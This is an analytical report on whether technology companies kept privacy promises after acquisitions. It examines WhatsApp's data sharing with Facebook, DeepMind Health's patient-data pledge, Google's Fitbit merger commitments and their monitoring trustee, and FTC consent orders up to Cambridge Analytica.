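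Four days after the announcement, EPIC and CDD filed a second complaint, asking the FTC to stop the transfer. They argued that more than a billion people had given their numbers under the old promise, that Rich's letter therefore required opt-in consent, and that a pre-set switch with a 30-day window was not consent. *In re: WhatsApp*, EPIC's case page, lists the complaints, the letter and a 2015 FTC blog post that repeated the opt-in rule, but no agency action on the second complaint. The FTC does not usually disclose investigations, so it may have looked into the complaint privately, but no public case followed from it. The agency did sue in December 2020 to undo the purchase, arguing that Facebook had bought a competitor to protect a monopoly. A federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025.

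WhatsApp had publicly withdrawn its pledge on marketing for people who joined after August 2016. For existing users who did not find the switch, the pledge is better described as broken, because WhatsApp applied new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. WhatsApp could argue that it had warned people in its merger clause and that Facebook was no longer a third party. No US court has decided between these readings. WhatsApp did not literally break Koum's older promise never to sell personal information, since giving data to a parent company is not a sale.

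### What European regulators stopped

European data-protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, so regulators could object to WhatsApp's data sharing with Facebook without having to prove that WhatsApp had broken a promise.

Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, announced an inquiry the day after the new terms appeared. In November 2016 Facebook agreed to stop using British users' WhatsApp data for advertising while it held talks with her. Denham concluded in March 2018 that WhatsApp had no lawful basis for sharing the data in this way, and WhatsApp signed an undertaking not to share it until it could comply with the GDPR. The data-protection commissioner in Hamburg, where Facebook has its German office, went further. In September 2016 he ordered Facebook to stop collecting the data of about 35 million German WhatsApp users and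 to delete anything it had already received. Facebook asked the local courts to suspend the order, and they refused.

WhatsApp made the same promise in the United States and Europe, but Americans who missed a 30-day deadline had their numbers used for advertising, while most Europeans did not. European regulators narrowed the sharing but did not end it. Facebook could still process WhatsApp data as a service provider, for example for security. In September 2021 the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for not telling people clearly enough what it did with their information, including what it shared with other Facebook companies.

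In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for a different reason: Facebook had supplied misleading information when the Commission reviewed the purchase in 2014. Facebook had said it could not reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that this was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. The 2016 terms depended on such matching, by phone number. Facebook said its errors were not intentional. The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price, and the approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook did combine the data. The episode is a reason to be careful with claims that a company is unable to misuse data. They are more reassuring than a promise not to, but someone outside the company has to check them.

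Acton's later account fits this finding. He left in September 2017 after disagreements about advertising, giving up shares worth about $850 million. A year later he told Forbes that Facebook had coached him to tell European regulators that merging the two companies' data would be very difficult. He said of the sale, "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit". Acton had fallen out with Facebook and had reason to distance himself from its decisions, so his account needs the support that the Commission's finding gives it. Koum announced his departure in April 2018, after disputes that the Washington Post reported were over data use and encryption. His exit meant that neither of the people who had made the original promises had any say in whether WhatsApp kept them.

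### Why messages stayed private and metadata did not

WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption on 5 April 2016, less than five months before it announced the data sharing. With this encryption, only the phones in a conversation can decrypt its messages.

Each phone generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to WhatsApp's server. When Ana writes to Ben for the first time, her phone fetches his public keys from the server and combines them with her private keys. Ben's phone combines his private keys with her public keys, and both phones arrive at the same secret number, which the server cannot work out from the public keys alone. The phones use that number to produce a new encryption key for every message and delete old keys as they go, so a thief who steals one message key can read only that message. The server relays the encrypted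 messages but cannot decrypt them. WhatsApp took this design from Signal, a smaller messaging app.

WhatsApp's server still needs a destination for each message, so the company handles metadata that it can read: the phone number on each account, the internet address a phone connects from, and who messages whom and when. If someone messages a cancer clinic, then a sister, then an employer's personnel office, WhatsApp could infer a good deal about that person without reading the messages.

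The technology did not force WhatsApp to share metadata. A service needs some of this information for a moment to deliver a message, but keeping it and passing it on are policy choices. Signal uses the same encryption and stores very little metadata. When an American grand jury demanded records on a user in 2016, Signal could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. Signal is a nonprofit with no advertising business, and Acton gave its foundation $50 million in 2018.

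Encryption also has gaps that WhatsApp acknowledges. If a user reports a conversation, the app sends recent messages from it to WhatsApp's reviewers. Messages to a business may pass through a company hired to handle them, which can be Meta itself. Until 2021, encryption did not cover chats backed up to Apple's or Google's servers, and encrypting those backups remained optional after that. WhatsApp also distributes the public keys and could in theory supply a false one, although users can detect this by comparing security codes.

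In January 2026 a group of users from several countries sued Meta in a federal court in San Francisco, alleging that it stores and can read virtually all WhatsApp messages. Their complaint relied on unnamed whistleblowers and included no technical analysis of the app. Meta called the allegation "categorically false and absurd". In an earlier, narrower suit, filed in September 2025, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data such as contact details and internet addresses. Meta disputed this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. His allegations concern data that the encryption does not cover, so they could be true even if Meta cannot read messages.

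Governments have put more direct pressure on the encryption. India's 2021 rules would require large messaging services to identify who first sent a given message, which WhatsApp says it could not do without breaking the encryption. It sued, and in 2024 its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the service would leave India if forced to comply. Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026) reports that the case was still open in December 2026 and describes a further dispute over rules that tie accounts to the SIM card in a user's phone. On the public evidence, WhatsApp has kept its promise about message content for ten years, even under pressure from the government of a country where it has hundreds of millions of users.

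### The 2021 policy and the Indian case

On 4 January 2021 WhatsApp announced another set of terms, which users had to accept by 8 February to keep using the service. *Appellate Tribunal Affirms Core Competition Concerns in WhatsApp-Meta Privacy Policy Case* (2025), by the Indian law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, lists usage logs, device identifiers, internet addresses and phone numbers among the data the new terms allegedly covered. This time there was no opt-out, though WhatsApp said it would still honour opt-outs made in 2016.

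Many people believed that Facebook would read their messages, and millions downloaded the rival apps Signal or Telegram. WhatsApp blamed misinformation, took out full-page newspaper advertisements in India, and moved the deadline for accepting the terms to 15 May. On 7 May it announced that nobody in India would lose an account or any functions for refusing, at least until the country had a data-protection law. The protest led WhatsApp to give users more time and soften the penalty for refusing, but the company did not withdraw the terms.

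The Delhi High Court had already upheld the 2016 change in September of that year, reasoning that users had entered a private contract and could delete their accounts if they disliked it. Legally India's *WhatsApp-Facebook Data Sharing* notes that the court attached a few restrictions, including a ban on sharing data WhatsApp had collected from existing users before 25 September 2016. This was much the same limit on old data that Rich had asked for in her letter and that the FTC never enforced. The challengers appealed, and the Supreme Court referred the case to five judges in 2017. It was still pending in February 2026.

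The 2021 terms led to a separate case under competition law. The Competition Commission of India (CCI) ordered an investigation in March 2021. WhatsApp tried to stop it, but its appeal against the order failed (Delhi High Court, 2022), as did a further attempt in the Supreme Court in October 2022.

The CCI ruled on 18 November 2024 that Meta, acting through WhatsApp, had abused a dominant position. It found that the "take it or leave it" terms were an unfair condition and that sharing WhatsApp data with other Meta companies made it harder for rivals to compete in online advertising. It fined Meta ₹213.14 crore (a crore is ten million), which Wolters Kluwer's *Analysing CCI's Order on WhatsApp's 2021 Privacy Policy* gives as $25.3 million. It also banned WhatsApp from sharing user data with other Meta companies for advertising for five years, and required it to let users opt out of sharing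 for other purposes unrelated to the messaging service.

Bhushan reproduces the CCI's calculation of the fine. Together, WhatsApp's turnover in India and Meta's display advertising turnover there averaged ₹13,321.52 crore a year from 2020 to 2022. The CCI took 4% of that, ₹532.86 crore, and then reduced it by 60%, partly because WhatsApp had not cut off people who refused the terms. The resulting fine equals a little over four days of the two businesses' turnover in 2022. WhatsApp's data was worth having because Meta's advertising business was so much larger. In 2022 WhatsApp took in ₹524.76 crore in India, while Meta's display advertising took in ₹17,494.04 crore, about 33 times as much.

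Both companies appealed, and on 4 November 2025 the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal ruled partly in their favour. It upheld the penalty and the finding of unfair terms, but lifted the five-year ban and rejected the finding that Meta had used its power in messaging to protect its position in advertising. The CCI's opt-out requirements covered purposes other than advertising, and extended to advertising only through a sentence about what would happen after the ban ended. The tribunal struck out that sentence along with the ban, so on a literal reading users had no choice about advertising, the use that mattered most.

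The CCI asked for a clarification. On 15 December the tribunal restored the safeguards and gave WhatsApp three months to make the changes. According to Rediff's *WhatsApp Data Sharing*, the tribunal reasoned that people are no longer being exploited if they can opt in or out at any stage, whether they use regular or optional features.

The companies took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 3 February 2026. Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta* reports that the judges called the policy "a decent way of committing theft of private information" and asked how ordinary users could understand its wording. Counsel for the companies replied that WhatsApp did not share all user data and could not read messages. Justice Joymalya Bagchi answered that the value lay in people's data footprints, and that courts would have to examine the encryption claim more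 closely. The Supreme Court of India's order from that day, *Meta Platforms, Inc versus Competition Commission of India & Ors* (2026), notes that Meta had already deposited the penalty and sets a final hearing for 15 April.

Three weeks later, on 23 February, the companies' lawyers told the Supreme Court of India that the companies would carry out the tribunal's directions by 16 March, and withdrew the request to suspend them. The court told the companies to file a sworn statement of compliance with the CCI. Thyagarajan reported in *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order* that the companies did not give up their appeals, and that the CCI had its own appeal seeking to restore the five-year ban.

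More than five years after WhatsApp announced the terms, Indian users have therefore gained a right to refuse that they did not have in 2021. By March 2023, 594.5 million users had already accepted the terms. The CCI's case was about market power, so it offers little help to customers of a small company that breaks a similar promise.

### Ads arrive in 2025

WhatsApp announced on 16 June 2025 that it would show advertisements in its Updates tab, which holds short-lived "status" posts and public channels. Facebook had planned ads there in 2018 and shelved the idea in early 2020. The company said it would choose ads using a person's country or city, language, the channels they follow and how they respond to ads. If someone has linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts, it also uses their ad preferences from those accounts. It does not use personal messages or calls.

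The founders' pledge on advertising lasted more than eleven years after the sale was announced, far longer than their pledge on data. It is fair to call the advertising pledge narrowed rather than broken, because Koum had promised no ads "interrupting your communication" and the ads do not appear inside chats. But in 2012 he had argued against advertising because it gives a company a reason to collect personal data, and ads in a separate tab still give it that reason. The ads came later to Europe than elsewhere, as WhatsApp told the Irish regulator that it would not show them in the EU before 2026.

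### Oculus and the Facebook login

Facebook bought Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, in 2014 for about $2 billion. Palmer Luckey, its founder, guaranteed on Reddit that owners would not need to log into Facebook every time they used the headset. He left in 2017. In August 2020 Facebook announced that new users would need a Facebook account from October, as would anyone who bought a later model. People with existing Oculus accounts could keep using them until January 2023, after which they might lose some functions.

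Luckey responded that Facebook had approved his promises at the time and that he had believed them. Facebook withdrew the guarantee rather than breaking it, because it gave notice and exempted existing accounts for more than two years.

The withdrawal did not last. Facebook stopped selling the headsets in Germany in September 2020 during talks with regulators there, and the German competition authority opened a case about the login requirement that December. In August 2022 Meta introduced separate accounts that did not require a Facebook profile. Customers had also complained loudly, so the German case was probably only part of the reason. It was also a smaller concession than giving up WhatsApp's metadata, because the new accounts still belonged to Meta.

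### What happens to apps that large companies buy

Both of these cases involve the same buyer, and people remember them because they went badly. *Big Tech Acquisitions* (2021), by the economists Pauline Affeldt and Reinhold Kesler, is more systematic. It covers about fifty purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft in which the target had an app in Google's Play store, and uses repeated snapshots of the store from 2015 to 2019 to compare the apps before and after the sale.

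About half of the apps were discontinued. Those that survived tended to become free and to request more of the permissions that the researchers classed as privacy-sensitive, such as access to a phone's location or contact list. One would expect this pattern if a large buyer earns more from data than from charging for an app, and it resembles what happened when WhatsApp dropped its fee.

But a permission shows only what an app can collect. An app may ask for access to contacts because its new owner wants the data or because it has added a feature for inviting friends, and the store listing looks the same in both cases. A study of this kind would also miss any change in data sharing that required no new permission. WhatsApp already had every user's phone number in 2014, so it could start sharing the numbers with Facebook without requesting one.

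Affeldt and Kesler also did not record what the apps had promised. Some apps that requested more access may never have made a privacy pledge, and others may have asked for users' consent first. The discontinued half is harder still to interpret, because an app that is no longer in the store has no permissions to compare, and its customer records may have been deleted or transferred to the buyer. The study supports the view that apps often request access to more data under a large new owner, but it does not estimate how often such owners break the promises they inherit.

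## Two health-data promises at Google: DeepMind Health and Fitbit

Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014 and the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit in January 2021. Both companies handled health data, and both purchases raised fears that Google would use the data for advertising. DeepMind responded with a public promise and appointed its own panel of outside reviewers. To buy Fitbit, Google had to accept conditions from the European Commission and let an outside trustee inspect its records. Because the two cases share an owner and a type of data, they give some idea of what legal force adds to a promise, although a hospital app and a consumer gadget differ in many ways.

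### Streams and 1.6 million patient records

In July 2015 DeepMind began working with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a National Health Service (NHS) body that runs hospitals in north London. Clinicians there wanted help with acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that affects 13% to 18% of people admitted to hospital. It has few early symptoms, so doctors depend on blood tests, and staff on a busy ward may not see the results for hours. DeepMind built a phone app called Streams, which did not use AI. It alerted doctors and nurses when a standard NHS formula flagged a patient's results.

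For testing, the hospital gave DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients in October and November 2015, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The hospital had signed the original agreement with Google UK, not DeepMind. After *New Scientist* drew attention to the arrangement in April 2016, the hospital and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a clearer contract, which DeepMind published with few redactions.

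Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in July 2016 that the company would never link patient data with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind Health later promised on its website that the data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services".

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data-protection law when it supplied the records for testing. The hospital had not told patients enough about this use, and they would not have expected it. Fiona Caldicott, the government's adviser on patient confidentiality, had already told the hospital that its legal basis for sharing the records was inappropriate, because DeepMind was testing software and not treating anyone. Denham did not fine the hospital, which signed an undertaking and commissioned an audit by the law firm Linklaters. The audit concluded in 2018 that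 the hospital's use of Streams at the time was lawful but needed some improvements.

Denham ruled against the hospital and not DeepMind because data-protection law placed the main duties on the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The Royal Free was the controller, and DeepMind was a data processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. DeepMind nevertheless admitted that it had concentrated on what clinicians wanted and underestimated both the rules on patient data and public fears about a technology company working in health: "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

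Andrew Prismall sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients, alleging misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024, because the patients' circumstances varied too much for a single claim to cover them all.

### What the review panel could and could not do

DeepMind announced its Independent Review Panel in 2016, when it launched DeepMind Health. The company chose nine people with relevant expertise. Suleyman wrote that he had known none of them beforehand and wanted people who would be angry and critical. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel. The reviewers were unpaid and signed no secrecy agreement. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to hire experts of their choice, and their only duty was to publish an annual report.

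For its 2017 report, the panel hired a security company and a lawyer. The security company found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of low severity and one of medium. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached patients' confidentiality. But the lawyer thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine patient records with its other data, which the contracts already prohibited. The panel praised DeepMind for publishing its contracts and for developing a tamper-resistant log of every use of patient data, which it was still developing a year later.

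In its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) considered whether DeepMind's promises would last. It asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law would still apply, but the panel could see nothing that would preserve DeepMind's promises to go further than the law required. It recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments reliable after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, "even where they are not legally binding".

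The panel also questioned the wording of the promise about Google. A DeepMind project on breast-cancer screening was going to use Google's cloud storage, and some readers might think this already broke the promise. The panel did not object to the storage, which many companies rent because it is secure, but it wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant. Without that explanation, the promise could sound absolute while leaving DeepMind to decide what it covered.

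By then the panel's terms were changing. The reviewers had asked for payment because their work was growing, and proposed £6,157 a year each. DeepMind asked for five working days' notice before the panel published anything outside the annual report, and its head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. These terms are not unusual, and the 2018 report was still critical. But the panel could only advise and publish, and it existed only as long as DeepMind wanted it to.

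### Google absorbs the unit

On 13 November 2018, five months after the panel's second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new health division at Google. It said the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended. The reviewers had warned about this kind of decision, but DeepMind did not need their consent to make it.

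Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had co-written a critical study of the Royal Free agreement, called the move "trust demolition". She argued that DeepMind had repeatedly promised the public that it would keep patient data separate from Google, but that no contract backed the promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that it could not transfer their contracts to Google without their consent.

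DeepMind's reply was accurate, but it answered only part of her criticism. The contracts limited what DeepMind could do with the data, and the panel found clear restrictions in every one it reviewed. However, Suleyman had made his promise to the public, and only the hospitals, not their patients, could refuse the transfer. Denham had also found the year before that the Royal Free had not fully protected its patients' interests.

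The contracts required Google to ask each hospital before taking over, and the hospitals could refuse. The Royal Free and several other trusts agreed, and Google took over their contracts in September 2019. Yeovil District Hospital, in south-west England, declined to transfer its own. The contracts could not prevent DeepMind Health itself from becoming part of Google.

Once Streams belonged to Google, patient data was linked to a Google product, which Suleyman had said would never happen. There is no public evidence that anyone linked the records to patients' Google accounts or used them for advertising. The promise is therefore best described as narrowed, although patients could reasonably call it broken.

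Google confirmed in August 2021 that it was retiring Streams as it reorganised its health business. Under the GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, a data processor must delete or return personal data when a service ends, whichever the controller chooses. The hospitals, as controllers, were therefore responsible for making sure that Google did so, and patients could not check for themselves.

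### Why a competition authority took an interest in Fitbit

In November 2019, Google agreed to buy Fitbit, which had more than 29 million active users, for $2.1 billion. It immediately said it would not use Fitbit's health and wellness data for Google ads. At that stage the pledge was a company statement, much like Suleyman's. In July 2020, Google offered the European Commission a binding version, hoping to avoid a four-month investigation (9to5Google, 2020). Google summed up its case in *An update on Fitbit*: "This deal is about devices, not data".

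The European Commission investigated anyway, and data was one of its main concerns. Google already had vast amounts of information for personalising ads. The Commission reasoned that adding Fitbit's records would make it harder for other advertising companies to compete, and that advertisers would pay more as a result. Some of the people it consulted worried that users would lose track of what happened to their health data. The Commission replied that this was a matter for privacy law, which already required explicit consent for the use of such data.

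So the ban on using Fitbit data for ads exists to protect Google's competitors, and users benefit as a side effect. Even so, the European Commission was stricter here than in 2014, when it approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp without conditions.

### The commitments of December 2020

The Commission approved the purchase on 17 December 2020. The full terms are attached to its decision, the European Commission's *Case M.9660* (2020).

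| Subject | What Google must do | What Google may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Keep health, fitness and workout-location data out of all its advertising services, including future ones | Use the data for other purposes, such as research and product development |
| Storage | Hold the data apart from anything its advertising systems can reach, and log who has access | Move data from Fitbit accounts to Google accounts |
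| Other Google services | Let users grant or refuse the use of their health and fitness data by services such as Search, Maps and YouTube | Use the data in its health services without offering this particular choice |
| Other companies' apps | Give them free access to users' data if the users consent | Replace Fitbit's data interface with a similar or better one |
| Other companies' devices | Let them work with Android phones on the same terms as its own devices | Build extra features for its own devices, if these do not impede the others |

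The definitions extend the advertising clause to readings from a device's sensors, information that users type in, and anything Google derives from either. If Google worked out from a woman's heart rate that she was sleeping badly, it could not use that conclusion to show her mattress ads. It also could not pass the data to another company to get it back for advertising. The clause does not cover location data from other Google apps, so Google Maps could still record that the woman had visited a sleep clinic.

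The clause protects users in the European Economic Area, which the commitments define as the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and the United Kingdom. It also protects people with accounts elsewhere who have used Google's or Fitbit's health apps from an internet address in the area for more than 30 consecutive days.

Google must keep the data in a restricted store. Before an engineer can access the data, Google must record the engineer's name, role and reason for access, and confirm that they do not report to anyone in advertising. Google then logs each visit. Before using the data in a service such as Google Assistant, the team running the service must submit a plan for where it will keep any copies and when it will delete them. The advertising ban also covers those copies.

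### How the trustee checks

A monitoring trustee audits these records twice a year. One basic check is whether anyone opened the store without Google's approval, and whether Google recorded a reason unrelated to advertising for every approval. This check works only if the logs are complete, so the trustee must also examine how Google produces them.

Google proposes the trustee and pays for it, but the European Commission must approve the choice. If the Commission rejects Google's first candidates and then at least two more, it can name a trustee itself. The Commission's *Monitoring Trustee in Case M.9660* (2021) records that it approved the London branch of ING, a Dutch bank, on 13 January 2021, the day before the sale closed. The commitments also require the trustee to appoint a technical expert at Google's expense, which seems useful when a bank has to inspect data storage.

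The trustee has a right of access to any Google records, staff, premises and technical information it reasonably needs, except legally privileged documents. It reports to the European Commission every six months, and must report promptly if it has reasonable grounds to conclude that Google has failed to comply. It can also share its reports with the Irish Data Protection Commission, Google's main privacy regulator in the EU.

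The trustee is in a stronger position than DeepMind's review panel was because Google cannot replace it without the Commission's approval or end the arrangement by moving Fitbit to another division. Payment alone does not explain the difference, since DeepMind also paid for its panel, as companies under FTC orders pay for their outside assessors. The panel was better for the public in one respect, because it had to publish its findings. The Fitbit commitments do not require the trustee to publish anything, and they forbid it to disclose Google's confidential information to outsiders.

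### Penalties, exceptions and the time limit

The Commission made its approval conditional on all five commitments in the table. If Google fails to meet one, the approval no longer applies. The Commission can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking a commitment. Alphabet took in about $350 billion in 2024, so the maximum would be around $35 billion. The Commission's fines are seldom close to the maximum, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than a year of daily penalties under an FTC order.

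The commitments last until 17 December 2030. In the final year, the Commission can extend the advertising and storage clauses by up to ten years if it gives its reasons. It cannot extend the clause on users' choice over other Google services.

Google can also ask the Commission to waive or change a commitment in exceptional circumstances, but it must show good cause and the trustee must send a report. The commitment stays in force while the Commission considers the request. DeepMind, in contrast, could decide for itself that its review panel no longer suited the business.

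The fast-track dispute procedure is open to app developers who lose access to users' data and to device makers who believe Google is treating them unfairly. The two sides have up to fifteen working days to negotiate, and the trustee proposes a solution. If they still disagree, the complainant can take the case to arbitration in London. The complainant only has to show a plausible case, and Google then has to produce evidence against it. The arbitrators can issue a preliminary ruling within a month and should normally finish within six months.

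A Fitbit owner cannot use this procedure. Owners who suspect that Google has used their heart rate for advertising can ask the trustee about it or complain to a regulator, but they would find it hard to gather evidence, because they cannot tell whether an ad for running shoes came from a workout, a web search or chance. App developers, by contrast, notice at once when their app loses access to data.

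Fortune (2020) reported that BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, thought the approval of Google's Fitbit purchase showed that merger control could not stop companies like Google from expanding their market power. Privacy International, a campaign group, said the purchase would make Google better able to exploit people's data. The commitments do little to answer these objections, since they restrict some uses of the data but let Google keep it.

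### The promise outside Europe

When the purchase closed in January 2021, Google announced that it would implement the commitments globally. In most countries outside Europe, however, no trustee checked whether Google kept them. Japan was an exception because its competition authority accepted similar commitments.

Google's *Undertaking to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020) offered Australia's regulator almost the same terms: a ban on using the data for advertising, separate storage and a monitoring trustee, for ten years with a possible ten more. Australian courts could have enforced it. The regulator refused the offer and continued its investigation, with a new decision date of 25 March 2021. Its chair, Rod Sims, doubted that anyone could effectively monitor and enforce a long-term promise about conduct in such a complex industry, and worried that Google would squeeze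 Fitbit's rivals out of the market.

Google completed the purchase in January without waiting for the decision. Sims's doubts were reasonable, but without the undertaking, Australians had to rely on Google's announcement. A regulator that rejects a promise as too weak needs to be able to stop the sale, because otherwise people may end up with less protection than the promise would have given them.

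In the United States, too, Google closed the deal before the competition authorities had finished their review. The Justice Department said it was still investigating, according to *Google closes Fitbit deal despite ongoing DOJ review* (McLaughlin, 2021). American privacy law gives Fitbit users less protection than European law does. The national medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but not consumer fitness trackers, according to *Is Your Fitbit Air Health Data Secure?* (Bonnett, 2026). Some states have their own health-data laws.

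The FTC could still act if Google secretly used American Fitbit data for ads, but Google could openly withdraw the promise for data it had not yet collected. In Europe, it would first need the Commission's permission.

### From Fitbit to Google Health

Google first said people could keep using their separate Fitbit accounts until at least early 2025, and later extended the deadline. The final date was 19 May 2026, according to Google's *FAQs on privacy* (2026). After that, anyone who wanted to keep using Fitbit had to move their data to a Google account. Those who refused could download or delete their data before Google began deleting it on 15 July. The Fitbit app became the Google Health app.

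Google had not promised that Fitbit owners' records would stay in a separate company's accounts, though some owners had probably assumed so in 2020. The commitments explicitly allowed for the move and required Google to put the transferred data in the restricted store. In 2019 Google had said that users would have the choice to "review, move, or delete their data". They had that choice in 2026, but they could no longer leave the data where it was.

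The app now includes an AI health coach built with Google's Gemini models. Users have to switch the coach on, and it can draw on past and future readings, menstrual-cycle records and, for paying subscribers who connect them, medical records. Google says it does not train the underlying models on conversations with the coach unless the user separately agrees to take part in research. It also says employees or contractors read the conversations only if the user sends feedback or gives the same kind of explicit consent. The commitments do not include these further promises.

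The commitments restrict advertising, not product development, so they do not forbid an AI coach. Google promised something narrower than "Google will not use my Fitbit data", and a user who remembers the promise that way may feel misled.

Google also says it will personalise some of its promotions based on how people use its health services and devices, for example to tell them when a device is on sale. Most people would call that advertising. But the commitments define "Google Ads" as services that provide search ads, display ads and related services, which may not include an email about Google's own watches. Such an email may also be based on which device someone owns rather than on their heart rate. These promotions are therefore not evidence of a violation, but they show how much the commitments' protection depends on the definition of "Google Ads".

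### New kinds of data and an old definition

Google drafted the commitments in 2020, when Fitbit data came mostly from Fitbit devices and from what users typed into the app. Their definition of protected health data refers to those two sources. Google Health can now also import records from hospitals and other companies' apps, and the definition, read literally, does not mention these sources.

In October 2026 Google announced a partnership with the period-tracking app Flo and said it would incorporate Flo into Google Health. TechRadar's *'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'* notes that privacy concerns followed the two companies' $56 million settlement of a lawsuit. Users had accused Flo of sharing intimate data with Google and others through tracking software in the app. Cycle data that a woman now imports from Flo does not come from a Google sensor, and she has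 not typed it into a Google app.

Another clause may fill this gap by requiring Google to treat a whole collection of data as protected if it stores protected data together with other data. Google therefore could not use Flo records for advertising if it stored them with Fitbit readings, but it might be able to if it stored them elsewhere. The trustee can find out where Google stores the records, but users cannot. Google must also update its list of protected data types every six months under the trustee's supervision, but it can add only types that fit the original definition.

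Google's public promise is broader in some ways. Google says in its FAQ that it will not use "health and wellness data" for ads, and it includes data from connected apps in that category. However, the FAQ lists medical records as a separate category, and it counts conversations with the coach as health and wellness data in one passage but not in another. Google could remove the ambiguity by stating plainly that it will use nothing in the Google Health app for advertising.

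Users can also choose to share their health data with other Google services, whose own privacy terms then apply. In Europe the advertising ban still covers protected data in those services, because each must keep its copies inaccessible to the advertising systems. If users later leave Google Health, they have to delete the copies in other services separately.

Google is also replacing the Fitbit Web API, the interface through which other companies' apps obtain users' data, with a Google Health version. The commitments allow this if access stays free and the new interface offers at least similar functions. Developers can test whether it does and use the arbitration procedure if it does not. Outsiders can check this commitment much more easily than the ban on advertising.

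### What is known about compliance

The best-known European complaints about Fitbit since the purchase concern data transfers, not advertising. In 2023 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to regulators in Austria, the Netherlands and Italy that Fitbit forced new users to agree to the transfer of their data outside the EU. Users could withdraw that consent only by deleting their accounts. Google could lose on this point without breaching the merger commitments, which do not cover such transfers.

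Google wrote of its advertising commitment in its May 2026 FAQ that "we continue to keep this commitment". The Commission's documents independently show that a trustee was in place before the purchase closed and has the power to inspect Google's systems, which makes Google's statement more credible for Europe than for most other places. But the trustee's reports go to the Commission, so the public cannot compare them with what Google says.

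On this evidence, Google has kept the advertising pledge for almost six years, through a change of accounts, a new app and the arrival of an AI coach. It did so even though its main business, advertising, gave it a reason to break the pledge. The law may not be the only reason, because Google made the promise before anyone required it to, and a scandal over health data could cost it more than better-targeted ads would earn. The commitments would matter most if Google decided that breaking the pledge was worth the risk, because it cannot withdraw the pledge in Europe on its own until at least December 2030.

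## Regulators' orders, hired assessors and inspectable software

A trustee inspects Google's handling of Fitbit data because Google needed a competition authority to approve its purchase of Fitbit. In the United States, outside checks on privacy pledges more often come from FTC consent orders. Facebook and Twitter each signed one, and the FTC later accused both companies of violating their orders and imposed stricter ones. The differences between the old and new terms show what the agency thought had gone wrong.

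### What Facebook agreed to in 2012

The FTC had accused Facebook of misleading users about how much of their data it shared with outside apps and how much control they had over that sharing. Facebook settled without admitting the allegation. The FTC's order, issued in July 2012, required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing their data beyond what their privacy settings allowed, a rule the agency later invoked over WhatsApp. The order also forbade Facebook to misrepresent how it protected people's information, and required it to have a written privacy programme and to tell the agency if it planned a merger or a bankruptcy filing. The order was due to last until July 2032, but a new federal complaint alleging a violation would restart the twenty-year term.

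Every two years, an outside professional had to assess the privacy programme. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. The assessor had to describe Facebook's controls, explain why they were appropriate and certify that they gave "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Facebook sent the first assessment to the FTC but could keep later ones until the agency asked for them.

The order did not define how to count violations. If a company misleads 87 million people and each counts as one violation, the maximum penalty of $16,000 per violation comes to about $1.4 trillion, which no court would impose. In practice, the size of a penalty depends largely on negotiation.

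The agency can also agree to end an order early, as it did with Rytr. If a court approved the order, a judge may object. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree between the FTC and TikTok, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

### How the assessments missed Cambridge Analytica

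Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz app, which about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about their users' friends, so Kogan's app could reach the data of as many as 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that built psychological profiles of voters.

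The data collection ran from 2014 to 2016, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, and Facebook's assessments were due in 2013, 2015 and 2017. CPO Magazine reports that PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired, repeatedly cleared the company. The last assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017. The Guardian revealed Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015, and Facebook then asked for the data to be deleted. People at Facebook therefore knew about the problem for more than a year of the period in which PwC found the company's controls effective.

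The order was partly at fault. It required the assessor to describe and certify the controls Facebook had chosen, but not to look for missing ones. PwC could confirm that Facebook had rules for app developers without checking whether developers obeyed them. Kogan also handed over the data outside Facebook's systems, where an assessor of those systems would not have seen it.

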